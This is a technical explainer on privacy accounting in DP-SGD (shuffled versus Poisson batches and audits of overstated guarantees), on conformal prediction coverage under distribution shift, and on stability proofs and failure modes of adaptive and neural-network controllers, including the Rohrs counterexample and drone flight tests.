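Take two datasets that are identical except that one contains a certain example and the other has a blank in its place. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair D and D′, in either order, and every set E of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ E) + δ.

One example can therefore multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Suppose an attacker tries to tell whether a patient's record was in the training data, and 1% of the time identifies a record as present when it is absent. If ε = 1 and δ is negligible, the attacker can correctly identify a record as present at most 2.7% of the time. If ε = 5, the limit is 148%, which does not restrict the attacker.

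The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. At each step, the algorithm draws a random batch of examples, computes a gradient for each one, and clips it, shrinking it to length C if it is longer. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). The algorithm then adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate of the sum, and uses the result to update the weights. Clipping ensures that no example can change the sum by more than C, and a larger σ hides a change of that size better.

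### Why random batches strengthen the guarantee

Under Poisson sampling, the algorithm flips a separate biased coin for every example at every step and includes the example with probability q. Let P be the probability of some result when a given example is in the batch, and Q the probability when it is not. Clipping and noise alone guarantee that P ≤ e^ε₀ × Q + δ₀ for some ε₀ and δ₀. If the dataset contains the example, the coin flip makes the probability of the result

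(1−q)Q + qP ≤ (1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1)) × Q + qδ₀.

If the dataset has a blank there, the probability is Q. The step's ε therefore falls from ε₀ to ln(1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1)), and the same bound holds with the two datasets exchanged. For ε₀ = 1 and q = 1%, the step's ε falls to about 0.017.

This argument holds only if the rest of the batch is unaffected by whether the example joins it, because otherwise Q would differ between the two cases. To cover a whole training run, the proof treats the steps as separate mechanisms and combines their privacy losses. This also requires the chance of inclusion to remain q even for an attacker who has seen every earlier step.

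Shuffling violates both requirements. Most training software puts the examples in random order and splits them into batches of equal size, so each example appears exactly once per pass (an epoch). An attacker who has ruled out all but one batch then knows the example is in the remaining one. Because the batch size is fixed, an example that joins a batch also takes another example's place.

The fixed batch size causes most of the privacy loss. Suppose there are four batches of three examples, in which the target contributes +1 to the sum and every other example contributes −1. Without noise, the sums might be −3, −3, −1 and −3. If a blank replaced the target, they would be −3, −3, −2 and −3. Either way, the attacker can see which batch has the target's place in it and only has to decide whether that sum is −1 or −2, so the shuffling has hidden nothing. Under Poisson sampling, knowing where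 the other examples went would not help the attacker work out where the target went.

When σ is small, the noise does not obscure this enough. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) compares the samplers for one epoch of 10,000 steps with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. ε is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling but above 10.99 with shuffling, which is almost the same as for batches in a fixed order that the attacker knows. For an attacker who accepts one false alarm in 100,000, the Poisson guarantee limits the detection rate to 0.007%, while the true guarantee for shuffling allows about 60%.

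The gap shrinks in absolute terms as the noise grows. At σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 with Poisson sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling, which is still a strong guarantee. For large enough ε, shuffling even needs a smaller δ than Poisson sampling does. But a developer who shuffles and reports the Poisson figure is quoting a theorem about a different algorithm. This practice is as old as DP-SGD itself: Abadi and colleagues wrote that they shuffled for efficiency and assumed independent picks "for ease of analysis".

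### Audits of shuffled training

A lower bound on ε shows that some attack exists, possibly on a contrived dataset. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured the leakage with a guessing game. They ran the algorithm many times, sometimes with a target example and sometimes with a blank, and had an attacker guess from the output which one was used. The attacker's error rates give a lower bound on ε. If the attacker detects the target in half the runs that include it and raises a false alarm in 1% of the runs with a blank, the definition requires e^ε to be at least about 50, so ε is at least 3.9.

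They took 101 combinations of noise, batch count and training length from two published studies, one on image classifiers and one on language models. The image study stated openly that it shuffled but reported Poisson guarantees, and the language study's code used a data loader that shuffles. Annamalai and colleagues did not retrain those models. They audited a simplified version of DP-SGD with the same settings and an attacker who controls the gradients of all the other examples. About two-thirds of the settings leaked substantially more than the Poisson analysis allows. For each dataset, the largest gap was:

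| Dataset | Noise σ | Claimed ε | Measured ε (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places-365 (images) | 1.00 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 3.00 | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| SST-2 (text) | 0.79 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| QNLI (text) | 0.87 | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| MNLI (text) | 0.73 | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Persona-Chat (text) | 0.82 | 2.99 | 11.08 |

The gap also appeared in real, though small, neural networks. A network trained on clothing images in batches of 100, with a claimed ε of 1.0, had a measured ε of at least 3.46 when the attacker could alter only one gradient in each batch besides the target's. With batches of 1,000, the measured value was 0.96, which revealed no violation. When the attacker could insert the target but alter nothing else, the measured ε never exceeded the claimed value, because nothing marked the batch that contained the target.

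The audits show that the published ε was wrong, though they don't suggest that someone could pull training records out of these models. The error is still serious, because differential privacy is supposed to hold even against attackers nobody has thought of yet. It gets worse when code cuts the data into batches first and then shuffles only the order of the batches, as some code does. With this kind of shuffling, a claimed ε of 0.1 was actually at least 1.00.

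Later audits can catch such mismatches with less computation. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes an auditor that needs a single training run, and tests it on three deliberate errors, including a wrong sampling rate. The claimed ε was 8, but the errors raised the true value to between 12.12 and 21.98. The auditor detected all three errors.

The software can also be at fault. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) reports that Opacus, a library that does offer Poisson sampling, computes its expected batch size from the number of training examples. That number is private when the guarantee is meant to hide whether a record was added or removed. The same audit found no violations in another library, JAX Privacy, but this does not prove that the library has none.

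Shuffling remains common. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that many large-scale implementations still prefer it for efficiency.

### How much noise shuffled training needs

Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, asked how little noise shuffled training can use before privacy fails, regardless of how the privacy loss is calculated. In one epoch of M steps, an attacker who knows every gradient except the target's can subtract the known gradients and rescale to get M numbers. These are all standard normal noise if the target is absent, but one of them is shifted upwards by 1/σ if the target is present.

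A simple attack reports the target whenever the largest number exceeds 1/σ. The largest of M standard normal draws rarely exceeds √(2 ln M), so if 1/σ is above that level, there are few false alarms. When the target is present, its own number exceeds 1/σ half the time. Ertan and van Dijk conclude that training must either satisfy

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

or give this attacker a substantial advantage. With 5,000 steps the threshold is 0.24. Below it, the attacker detects the target more than half the time with fewer than 10% false alarms. More data barely helps, because the threshold falls so slowly. At 23 million steps it is still 0.17.

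This attack doesn't use the fixed batch size, so it also works against Poisson sampling. Its advantage is then about 63% of what it is under shuffling, because the target never enters a batch in 37% of runs.

The threshold is a minimum, and meeting it doesn't make training private. With σ exactly at the threshold on the CIFAR-10 images and batches of 128, ε was at least 19.5 after one epoch and 103.7 after ten. The same noise cut test accuracy after ten epochs from 80.1% to 40.4%. This drop probably overstates how much accuracy must be lost for privacy, since Ertan and van Dijk tuned most of the training settings without noise and then kept them. With batches of 4,096, accuracy fell only from 45.9% to 38.3%. Useful guarantees still need considerably more noise than this minimum, and large batches to limit the loss of accuracy.

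### Poisson sampling at scale

The direct remedy is to run the algorithm that the proof describes. Poisson batches vary in size, which is awkward for hardware built for fixed shapes, and drawing random examples from a dataset too large for memory is slow. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) set a maximum batch size, filled smaller batches with zero-weight dummy examples, and dropped random examples from larger ones. They prepared the batches in advance with a parallel data-processing job. At equal noise, models trained this way were about as accurate as those trained with shuffling. For a given small ε, they were more accurate, because shuffling needs more noise to meet the same guarantee.

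Dummy examples don't affect the proof because they add nothing to the sum, but dropping examples breaks it because adding the target to a full batch can push another example out. Ganesh (2025), in *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling*, gives the original correction, which raises δ to δ + e^ε × η, where η reflects the chance of an overflow, and then derives a tighter one. The correction hardly matters for large batches. For example, a Poisson batch that averages 518,000 examples has a standard deviation of about 720. A limit ten standard deviations above the average is only 1.4% larger than the average, and a batch would exceed it about once in 10²³ steps.

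*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) presents a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained this way and released. Its training was private from the start, with ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The data loader draws truncated Poisson batches during training, almost as fast as an ordinary loader, and dummy examples make up less than 2% of each batch.

VaultGemma's settings show how much random sampling contributes to the privacy guarantee. Its 13 trillion training tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens. Training uses 100,000 batches averaging 518,000 sequences, so each sequence is used about four times on average. Four passes in a fixed order with the same noise would have given an ε of about 26.

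The guarantee covers one sequence, and two copies count as separate examples. The training mixture could include a document up to seven times. Under the standard group-privacy rule, seven copies raise ε from 2 to as much as 14, which is very little protection in the worst case. Differential privacy doesn't require independent training examples, but protecting each example separately gives a secret less protection when several examples contain it.

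In practice, VaultGemma's developers detected no memorised continuations when they prompted it with 50-token openings from about a million training samples, whereas all the non-private Gemma models produced some. Private training also weakened the model, which answered 11.2% of questions correctly on the TriviaQA benchmark, compared with 39.8% for the similarly sized Gemma 3 1B.

### Independence between examples is enough

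Other samplers keep only part of the independence in Poisson sampling. *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) puts each example into one randomly chosen batch per epoch, independently of the other examples. Each example appears exactly once per epoch, as with shuffling, so the steps are not independent. Yet at practical settings, the privacy is similar to or better than that of Poisson sampling. This supports the view that shuffling leaks information mainly because its fixed batch sizes make the examples' batch assignments depend on one another.

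Dong and Özgür (2026), in *Less Random, More Private*, studied a generalisation in which each example takes part in exactly k of the T steps, chosen at random and independently of other examples. They proved that when the noise is very small or very large, no scheme that treats examples independently is more private for the same average participation. Under Poisson sampling with an average of ten steps per example, about one example in 300 takes part in 20 or more, and those examples leak the most. Fixing the number of steps removes this variation, and in realistic settings it reduced the noise needed for a given guarantee by up to 9.6%.

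Because the steps are dependent, their privacy losses can't simply be combined step by step, so Dong and Özgür estimate the guarantee by simulation, with a formal check that allows for sampling error. *Counting on Dummies* (2026) extends the analysis of both Poisson sampling and this fixed-participation scheme to batches with a maximum size, which makes either scheme practical on ordinary hardware.

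### How conformal prediction gets its coverage

Conformal prediction needs only exchangeable data, and it works with any model, however inaccurate. When a question has a list of possible answers, the method returns a set of them instead of an interval. The usual version starts with a score for how badly an answer fits a question. For a language model answering multiple-choice questions, the score could be 1 minus the probability that the model gives the answer. The developer then computes the correct answer's score for each question in a calibration set that was not used in training.

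Suppose there are 99 calibration questions and the target is 90% coverage. The threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. For a new question, the system returns every answer whose score is at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, the system returns every answer with a probability of at least 15%. When the model gives five options probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10%, 3% and 2%, the system returns the first two.

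The guarantee follows from ranking the score of the new question's correct answer together with the 99 calibration scores. If the 100 questions are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the correct answer exactly when the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, which happens when its rank is 90 or below. The probability of this is 90%, and ties can only raise it. For n calibration questions and an allowed miss rate α, the same argument gives coverage of at least 1 − α if the threshold is the calibration score at position (n+1)(1−α), rounded up, in order from smallest to largest.

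The proof uses exchangeability to treat all ranks as equally likely, and it assumes nothing else about the data or the model. So a poor model still gets 90% coverage, but its prediction sets will contain many answers.

The 90% coverage guarantee is also an average over both calibration sets and questions. With 99 i.i.d. calibration questions, true coverage varies around 90% from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Coverage can also differ between types of question. Suppose that four-fifths of the questions are easy and one-fifth are hard, and that the prediction sets miss the correct answer on 5% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones. The overall miss rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, as guaranteed, but someone who asks only hard questions gets 70% coverage.

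### When the inputs change

The mix of questions can change after calibration, which is a case of distribution shift. If users start asking only hard questions, 30% of the correct answers' scores exceed the threshold, so coverage falls to 70%. Over 1,000 questions, the system misses 300 correct answers instead of 100. This drop may not be visible in the output. The sets might grow, which would be some warning, but a model that is confidently wrong about unfamiliar questions returns small sets that leave out the correct answer.

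**Reweighting for a known shift.** *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends the theorem to cases where the inputs change but the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. Each calibration question gets a weight equal to the frequency of its type in deployment divided by its frequency in calibration. The threshold becomes the score at which the calibration weights add up to 90% of the total, which includes a weight for the new question.

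In the example, suppose 79 of the calibration questions are easy and 20 are hard. Easy questions no longer occur, so each has a weight of zero. Hard questions now make up all inputs instead of about a fifth, so each has a weight of about 5. The weights of the 20 hard calibration questions and the new question add up to 105, and 90% of that is 94.5. Nineteen hard questions have a combined weight of 95, so the threshold is the 19th smallest score among the hard calibration questions. This restores coverage of at least 90% for the new mix.

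With weighting, only 20 of the 99 questions still count, so coverage varies by about 6 percentage points from one calibration set to another instead of 3. The developer also has to know the weights. This is easy for two labelled types of question, but for free text the developer has to estimate how much more likely each prompt has become. Weighting cannot help with a type of question that never occurred in calibration, or when the correct answers change, as they do when a medical guideline is revised.

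**Bounding the loss.** The theorem of Barber and colleagues, which limits the shortfall in coverage by how much swapping two data points changes the distribution, doesn't require anyone to know the form of the shift. It also has a weighted version, in which the developer fixes weights between 0 and 1 in advance, usually lower for older data:

shortfall ≤ Σ wᵢ × d(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Suppose questions arrive independently while their distribution drifts by at most 0.001 per question in total variation distance. Swapping the new question with one k places back then changes the joint distribution by at most 0.002k. With 99 equally weighted calibration questions, the coverage shortfall is at most 9.9 percentage points. If each question's weight is 5% lower than the next one's, the bound falls to 3.7 points, because the older questions, which differ most from the new one, count for less. This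 weighting also makes the threshold less stable, since the weighted sample is equivalent to about 39 equally weighted questions.

This theorem replaces the 90% guarantee with one that depends on an assumed speed of drift. It is also little use against a sudden change. If every calibration question predates the change, favouring the recent ones does not help, and the bound allows a large loss of coverage.

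**Adapting as errors occur.** Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped all assumptions about the data. Their method changes the allowed miss rate after every answer:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − miss(t)),

where α is the target rate, γ is a small step size, and miss(t) is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise. With α = 10% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the allowed rate by 0.009, which enlarges later sets, and each success raises it by 0.001. The two balance when exactly one set in ten misses.

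The proof relies on α(t) staying between −γ and 1 + γ for any data. If α(t) falls below 0, the system returns every possible answer and cannot miss, so α(t) rises again. If α(t) goes above 1, the system returns nothing and always misses, so α(t) falls. Summing the updates over T questions gives a total change in α(t) of γT times the gap between the target and the actual miss rate. Since the total change is limited, the gap must shrink as T grows. If α(t) starts at 10% and γ = 0.01, the gap is at most 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 questions and 0.9 points after 10,000.

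The method does not guarantee coverage for any particular question or period. A system can still satisfy the theorem if it misses 30% of answers for a month and then hardly any for the next few months, or if it returns every possible answer nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time. A larger γ corrects errors sooner but makes the sets vary more in size.

The updates also require the correct answer to arrive after each prediction. An electricity demand forecaster gets it within hours, but the operator of a language model that answers open questions may never get it without paying people to check, since a model used as a judge may make the same mistakes as the model it is judging.

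## Bounded weights in controllers that learn while they run

Adaptive controllers respond to their own errors by adjusting gains or network weights while they steer an aircraft or a robot. Engineers use them when nobody knows a machine's dynamics exactly, or when the dynamics may change suddenly, for example if a control surface jams. A gain or a weight does not automatically stay in a narrow range, unlike the miss rate in adaptive conformal inference, and a rule that responds to errors also responds to noise. The stability proofs therefore depend on bounds that designers have to assume or enforce.

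### A stability proof for one gain

Suppose a machine's output y should stay at zero but tends to move away from it. The output follows y' = ay + u, where y' is its rate of change, u is the control signal, and a is a positive number that the designer does not know. Setting u = −ky makes the output shrink if the gain k is larger than a. The controller can find such a gain with the learning rule k' = y², which raises k until the output has died away.

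To prove that this works when a = 1, choose any gain above 1 as the ideal gain, say 2, and define

V = ½y² + ½(k − 2)².

This is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that here combines the output error and the gain error. Its rate of change is

V' = y·y' + (k − 2)·k' = (1 − k)y² + (k − 2)y² = −y².

The learning rule makes k cancel out, so V cannot rise. The output and the gain therefore stay bounded, and a further step shows that the output goes to zero. The designer does not need to know the ideal gain, because it appears only in the proof. The actual gain need not converge to it. If y starts at 1 and k at 0, for example, k settles at about 2.41.

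### The neural version

For most machines the unknown part is a whole function. Akbari, Griffis and colleagues (2023), in *Lyapunov-Based Dropout Deep Neural Network (Lb-DDNN) Controller*, study systems of the form x' = f(x) + u, where x is the state, such as a list of positions and speeds, and f is unknown. The state should follow a desired path x_d, and the tracking error is e = x − x_d. A network Φ(x, θ) with weights θ estimates f, and the controller applies

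u = x_d' − Φ(x, θ) − k₁e − k₂ sgn(e).

The first term moves the state along the path, and the second cancels the estimated dynamics. The third and fourth push back against the error, the third in proportion to its size and the fourth with fixed strength k₂.

The proof compares θ with the ideal weights θ*, for which f(x) = Φ(x, θ*) + ε(x) with a small approximation error ε. Write w = θ* − θ for the weight error. The difference between the ideal network's output and the actual one's is Jw + R, where J contains the slopes of the output with respect to the weights, and R is what remains because the network is not linear in its weights. The Lyapunov function again adds the two kinds of error:

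V = ½|e|² + |w|²/(2γ),

where γ is the learning rate. With the learning rule θ' = γJᵀe, the terms containing Jw cancel, just as k did before. If ε never exceeds ε_max and R never exceeds R_max, this leaves

V' ≤ −k₁|e|² − (k₂ − ε_max − R_max)|e|.

If k₂ is larger than ε_max + R_max, V never rises and the tracking error goes to zero. The proof relies on three assumptions:

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it |
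|---|---|
| The norm of the ideal weights is at most a known number W | To limit R, and to justify stopping the actual weights at W |
| With the ideal weights, the network is within ε_max of f throughout a bounded region | To choose k₂ |
| The state never leaves that region | To apply the other two at every moment |

Approximation theorems support the assumption of bounded weights, since a large enough network can match any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. However, the theorems do not usually specify how large the ideal weights are.

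The fixed-strength term reverses direction the instant the error changes sign, which no real motor can do, and rapid switching can set off vibrations. Without the term, V can rise whenever the tracking error is small, so the proof no longer rules out drift in the weights.

Many designs therefore add leakage, which constantly pulls the weights back towards zero. Inanc, Gurses and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Network Adaptive Control with Long Short-Term Memory*, use it to show that V falls whenever either the tracking error or the weight error is large. They conclude that both errors are uniformly ultimately bounded, meaning they enter a region of known size after a finite time and stay there. They also assume known bounds on the ideal weights, which they describe as a standard assumption in the literature.

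### Keeping the state where the network is accurate

The third assumption looks circular. The network approximates f only inside the region, so the proof that V falls applies only while the state is there, but the state stays there only if V falls.

A careful proof avoids the circle by restricting the starting point. Suppose the state did leave the region, and consider the moment when it first reached the edge. Until then the approximation held, so V had not risen and

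|e|² ≤ |e(0)|² + |w(0)|²/γ.

If the region contains every state that close to the desired path, with some margin, the state cannot have been at the edge, which is a contradiction. Akbari and colleagues use this kind of argument, restricting the initial tracking error and weight error together.

The restriction on the weight error is necessary because V can fall while the tracking error grows. With γ = 1, if the tracking error rises from 1 to 2 while the weight error falls from 3 to 2, V drops from 5 to 4. Inanc and colleagues restrict only the starting tracking error in their proof, and argue that the state cannot cross the edge of the region because V is falling there. Their proof has a gap because a falling V does not prevent the state from crossing that edge.

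Nobody can measure the starting weight error, because the ideal weights are unknown. If both the ideal and the starting weights have norm at most W, the weight error is at most 2W. With W = 10, γ = 1 and a starting tracking error of 1, the formula allows the tracking error to reach 20. The network must then be accurate over a region at least that wide. A wider region may need larger ideal weights, which allow a larger tracking error and so require an even wider region.

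Faster learning is one way to lower the limit on the tracking error. With γ = 100, the same formula gives a limit of 2.2. But faster learning also makes the weights respond more strongly to disturbances.

### Drift under a vanishing disturbance

A disturbance can make V increase in the single-gain controller. Suppose the machine follows y' = y + u + d, where d is an outside disturbance such as wind or sensor error, and the controller still uses u = −ky and k' = y². The rate of change of V is then −y² + yd, which is positive whenever y and d have the same sign and y is smaller in magnitude.

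The proof can still be repaired if the disturbance d dies out fast enough that the integral of d² over all time is finite. Since yd is at most ½y² + ½d², V' is at most −½y² + ½d², so V stays bounded, and so does the gain.

A disturbance that vanishes more slowly can defeat the controller. Let s = 1 + 5t, where t is time, and let

d = s^(−1/5) − s^(−2/5) − 2s^(−7/5).

For initial values y = 1 and k = 1, the exact solution is y = s^(−2/5) and k = s^(1/5). Differentiating gives y' = −2s^(−7/5), which equals y − ky + d after the other terms cancel, and k' = s^(−4/5), which equals y².

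| Time | Disturbance d | Output y | Gain k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6.2 seconds | 0.23 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 5.6 hours | 0.09 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 63 years | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 100 |

The disturbance and the output y both go to zero, yet the gain k grows without limit. The learning rule can only raise k, and although y² shrinks, its total over time is infinite.

In this example the growth is slow and harmless, because the idealised machine is stable at any gain above 1. Real machines have delays that the model leaves out. A standard stability test shows that if the control signal passes through two lags of 0.1 seconds each before it acts, the loop becomes unstable when k exceeds 16.2.

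A constant disturbance of 0.1 would take about 33 hours to push the gain k high enough to make the loop unstable. Meanwhile, the output settles near 0.1/(k − 1), which shrinks as k grows and is below 0.01 just before the loop becomes unstable. An operator watching only the output would see the controller improving until it failed. With a disturbance of 0.01, failure would take about 135 days, because the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance. Raising the learning rate to 100 would cut the 33 hours to about 20 minutes.

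### Bursts of oscillation

With several adjustable gains, drift can lead to temporary bursts of oscillation instead of permanent failure. Consider a controller that computes u = θ₁y + θ₂r, where y is the output and r is its commanded value. If the command is constant and the output matches it, u equals (θ₁ + θ₂)r, so the pairs (−1, 2) and (−10, 11) produce the same control signal, although the second responds ten times as strongly to changes in y. Noise can move the gains along the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 1 without any visible effect until the feedback becomes too strong and the loop starts to oscillate. The oscillation makes y differ from r, which provides the information needed to correct the gains. They may then return to safe values, and the oscillation stops until the next burst.

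In a 1985 paper, the control theorist Brian Anderson traced such bursts to a lack of persistent excitation. A system has persistent excitation if, over every time window of some fixed length, its signals vary in enough different ways to determine all the adjustable gains. In the example, a constant command does not provide persistent excitation because it determines only the sum of the two gains.

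### The Rohrs counterexample

By 1980, theorists had proved that several families of adaptive controllers were stable from any starting state. The proofs assumed that there were no disturbances and that the designer knew the machine's relative degree, which reflects how many lags separate the control signal from the output.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, argued that no real machine satisfies either assumption, because every machine has fast dynamics missing from its model and nobody can isolate it from disturbances such as mains hum. They concluded that engineers could not confidently use any of the algorithms they examined. The thesis behind this work, *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* (Rohrs, 1982), covers a wide class of continuous-time and discrete-time algorithms.

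The earlier conference paper reported instability from disturbances of a few millionths, but Bernie Cyr and Petar Kokotovic pointed out errors in its simulations. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) contains the corrected simulations. Most of the corrected runs used disturbances between 0.5 and 3, and the instability remained.

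The simulated controller was designed for a first-order machine with transfer function 2/(s + 1), where s is now the standard frequency variable. The real machine's transfer function also contained the factor 229/(s² + 30s + 229), a fast and heavily damped response that few designers would consider a problem. The simplified machine is stable at any positive feedback gain, but the standard stability test gives a limit of about 17 for the real machine. The gain started at 0.65, well below that limit.

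| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output appears to settle, then becomes unstable |
| 0 | 3 | output settles for a long time, then becomes unstable |

Rohrs and colleagues identified two mechanisms. At 16.1 radians per second, the extra lag delays the feedback by half a cycle, so each correction has the wrong sign and strengthens the oscillation. The other mechanism is drift, which can occur at any frequency. The learning rule multiplies the error by a measured signal and sums the result over time. If the error and the signal both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, their product generally has a non-zero average, since sin² averages one half, so the sum keeps growing. A disturbance of limited size can therefore make the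 gains change indefinitely.

They found that a disturbance of any size would make the gains drift until the system became unstable, if it lasted long enough. As in the single-gain example, the time this took was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output.

### Sufficient conditions and absurdly large bounds

Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues (2010) write in *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control* that the Rohrs result led to an "ideological controversy" and that papers by Karl Åström and Anderson explained the instabilities in detail.

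Anderson replied that the condition Rohrs and colleagues had violated was sufficient for stability but not necessary. The stability proofs require a transfer function in the error loop to be positive real, which means, among other things, that it never shifts a sine wave by more than 90 degrees. With the missing dynamics included, the shift was 133 degrees at 8 radians per second, yet the simulation with a command at that frequency showed no instability. This is consistent with Anderson's point, although a finite run cannot rule out a later failure. His reply does not solve the problem of drift, because a disturbance at the same frequency did make the system unstable.

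Anderson also warned that a theorem that guarantees bounded signals may still allow absurdly large ones. In the single-gain controller, for example, if the gain starts at zero and there is no disturbance, the output peaks at √(y(0)² + a²) before it falls to zero. With a = 10 and a starting output of 0.01, the peak is about 10, a thousand times the starting value. An aircraft might not survive such a peak, even though the signal stays bounded as the theorem guarantees. With a learning rate of γ, the peak is roughly a/√γ, so slower learning delays drift but permits larger swings at the start.

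### Projection, leakage and excitation

**Projection** keeps the weights inside a chosen set by removing the outward part of the update when a weight vector reaches the edge. If the set is convex and contains the ideal weights, this never increases the weight error, so the Lyapunov proof still works. If the ideal weights lie outside the set, the proof fails at this step. For example, if projection limits a weight to at most 5 and its ideal value is 8, the weight error cannot fall below 3.

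In the single-gain example with two lags, a cap of 10 would keep the loop stable and hold the output near 0.011 under a disturbance of 0.1. But the designer has to know that the required gain lies below the cap and that the loop is stable at the cap. If a were 12, no gain under the cap would stabilise the machine.

In the 2011 conference paper *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues proved that projection can also handle unmodelled dynamics. Their theorem covers linear machines whose full state is measurable and holds for any starting state. Projection bounds the gains regardless of the tracking error, so the rest of the proof can treat the loop as a linear system with bounded, changing gains.

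The theorem requires the product of several quantities, including the bound on the feedback gains and the strength of the unmodelled dynamics, to stay below one quarter. A larger bound is more likely to include the ideal gains, but doubling it halves the strength of the unmodelled dynamics that the theorem covers. The corresponding theorem for time delays is even more restrictive, because its condition essentially requires a machine that is already stable without control.

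**Leakage** replaces the learning rule k' = y² with k' = y² − σk, where σ is a small positive number. With σ = 0.01 and a disturbance of 0.1, the gain settles at about 1.76 instead of growing, but the output settles at 0.13, about twelve times as far from zero as with the cap of 10. Leakage also causes an error when there is no disturbance. Once the output is near zero, the gain decays until it falls below 1, and the output grows again. The gain eventually settles at 1 and the output at 0.1, whereas the original rule would bring the output to zero.

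A variant called e-modification, which Inanc and colleagues use, makes the leak proportional to the size of the tracking error, so the leak stops when the error is zero. Real disturbances usually keep the error above zero, so some leakage remains.

**Persistent excitation** removes the cause of the drift. If the commands are varied enough and the model is otherwise correct, the gains converge exponentially to their correct values, which also helps them resist small disturbances. The drawback is that the machine has to be kept moving in varied ways. In standard linear theory, a sine wave provides enough information for two gains, so a controller with four gains needs at least two frequencies. Akbari and colleagues simulated a network with 670 weights, and even very varied commands may not determine them all, because many different sets of weights can give a network the same outputs.

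The choice of frequencies also affects stability. In the Rohrs simulations, the commands at 8 and 16.1 radians per second had the same form, but only the faster one made the system unstable.

### The Rohrs example in flight

Xargay and colleagues recreated the Rohrs example on a small drone. One of them, Lena Valavani, had co-written the original papers. The drone's commercial autopilot followed turn-rate commands, and an adaptive controller adjusted these commands before they reached the autopilot. The researchers used software to add slow, lightly damped dynamics that the adaptive controller had not been designed for. They then commanded a turn that oscillated at 1.6 radians per second, the frequency at which the combined system lagged by half a cycle.

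| Controller | Result in flight |
|---|---|
| Standard adaptive controller | Gains drifted, and commands exceeded 100 degrees per second |
| The same with learning rates 1.5 times higher | Slow drift, then a sudden blow-up of the gains |
| With e-modification | Stable, but did not follow even the constant part of the command |
| L1 adaptive controller | Stable, and followed the constant part but not the oscillation |

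Even without the added dynamics, the standard controller's gains slowly diverged in flight.

L1 adaptive control estimates the combined effect of everything unknown, learns very quickly, and passes its correction through a filter that removes fast oscillations. In one flight, researchers let the standard controller become unstable, then switched to L1, which restored stability in about 1.5 seconds.

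L1 control uses projection, and its proof assumes a limit on how steeply the unknown effects can change with the output. In another flight, the projection bounds were too tight for the turbulence, and the controller oscillated for about three seconds. The developers of L1 control co-wrote the study, which acknowledges that further tuning might improve the results for e-modification.

The team first ran the experiments with the real autopilot hardware connected to a simulated aircraft. In one run, the standard controller tracked slow commands well but produced a 20-second burst when the command sped up to 1 radian per second. Its gains then settled at new values and it tracked well again. Xargay and colleagues thought the drone would probably have been lost without the autopilot's built-in limits on commands.

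Another simulation shows that a controller can recover from a disturbance once and fail the next time. The team added a lightly damped vibration to the simulated aircraft and an oscillating disturbance to its sensor signal. The standard controller recovered from the disturbance in about 10 seconds. When the team removed the disturbance and later applied it again, the gains started to drift immediately and the system became unstable.

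The simulations also tested the kind of emergency that adaptive control is meant for. The left aileron jammed and later became free again.

| Controller | Recovery after the jam | After the aileron became free |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot alone | about 20 seconds | not reported |
| Standard adaptive controller | about 20 seconds | unstable |
| With e-modification | about 35 seconds | recovered in about 50 seconds |
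| L1 adaptive controller | about 15 seconds | recovered in about 15 seconds |

In this test, the autopilot without adaptation recovered from the jam as quickly as the standard adaptive controller. L1 control recovered about five seconds sooner. The other two adaptive controllers recovered no faster, and one of them introduced a new way to fail.

### What deep-network controllers still assume

The bound on the ideal weights is harder to justify for deep networks, because a designer has no physical quantity to compare it with. An aircraft engineer may know roughly how strongly an elevator affects pitch, but nobody has a comparable estimate for the norm of 670 weights.

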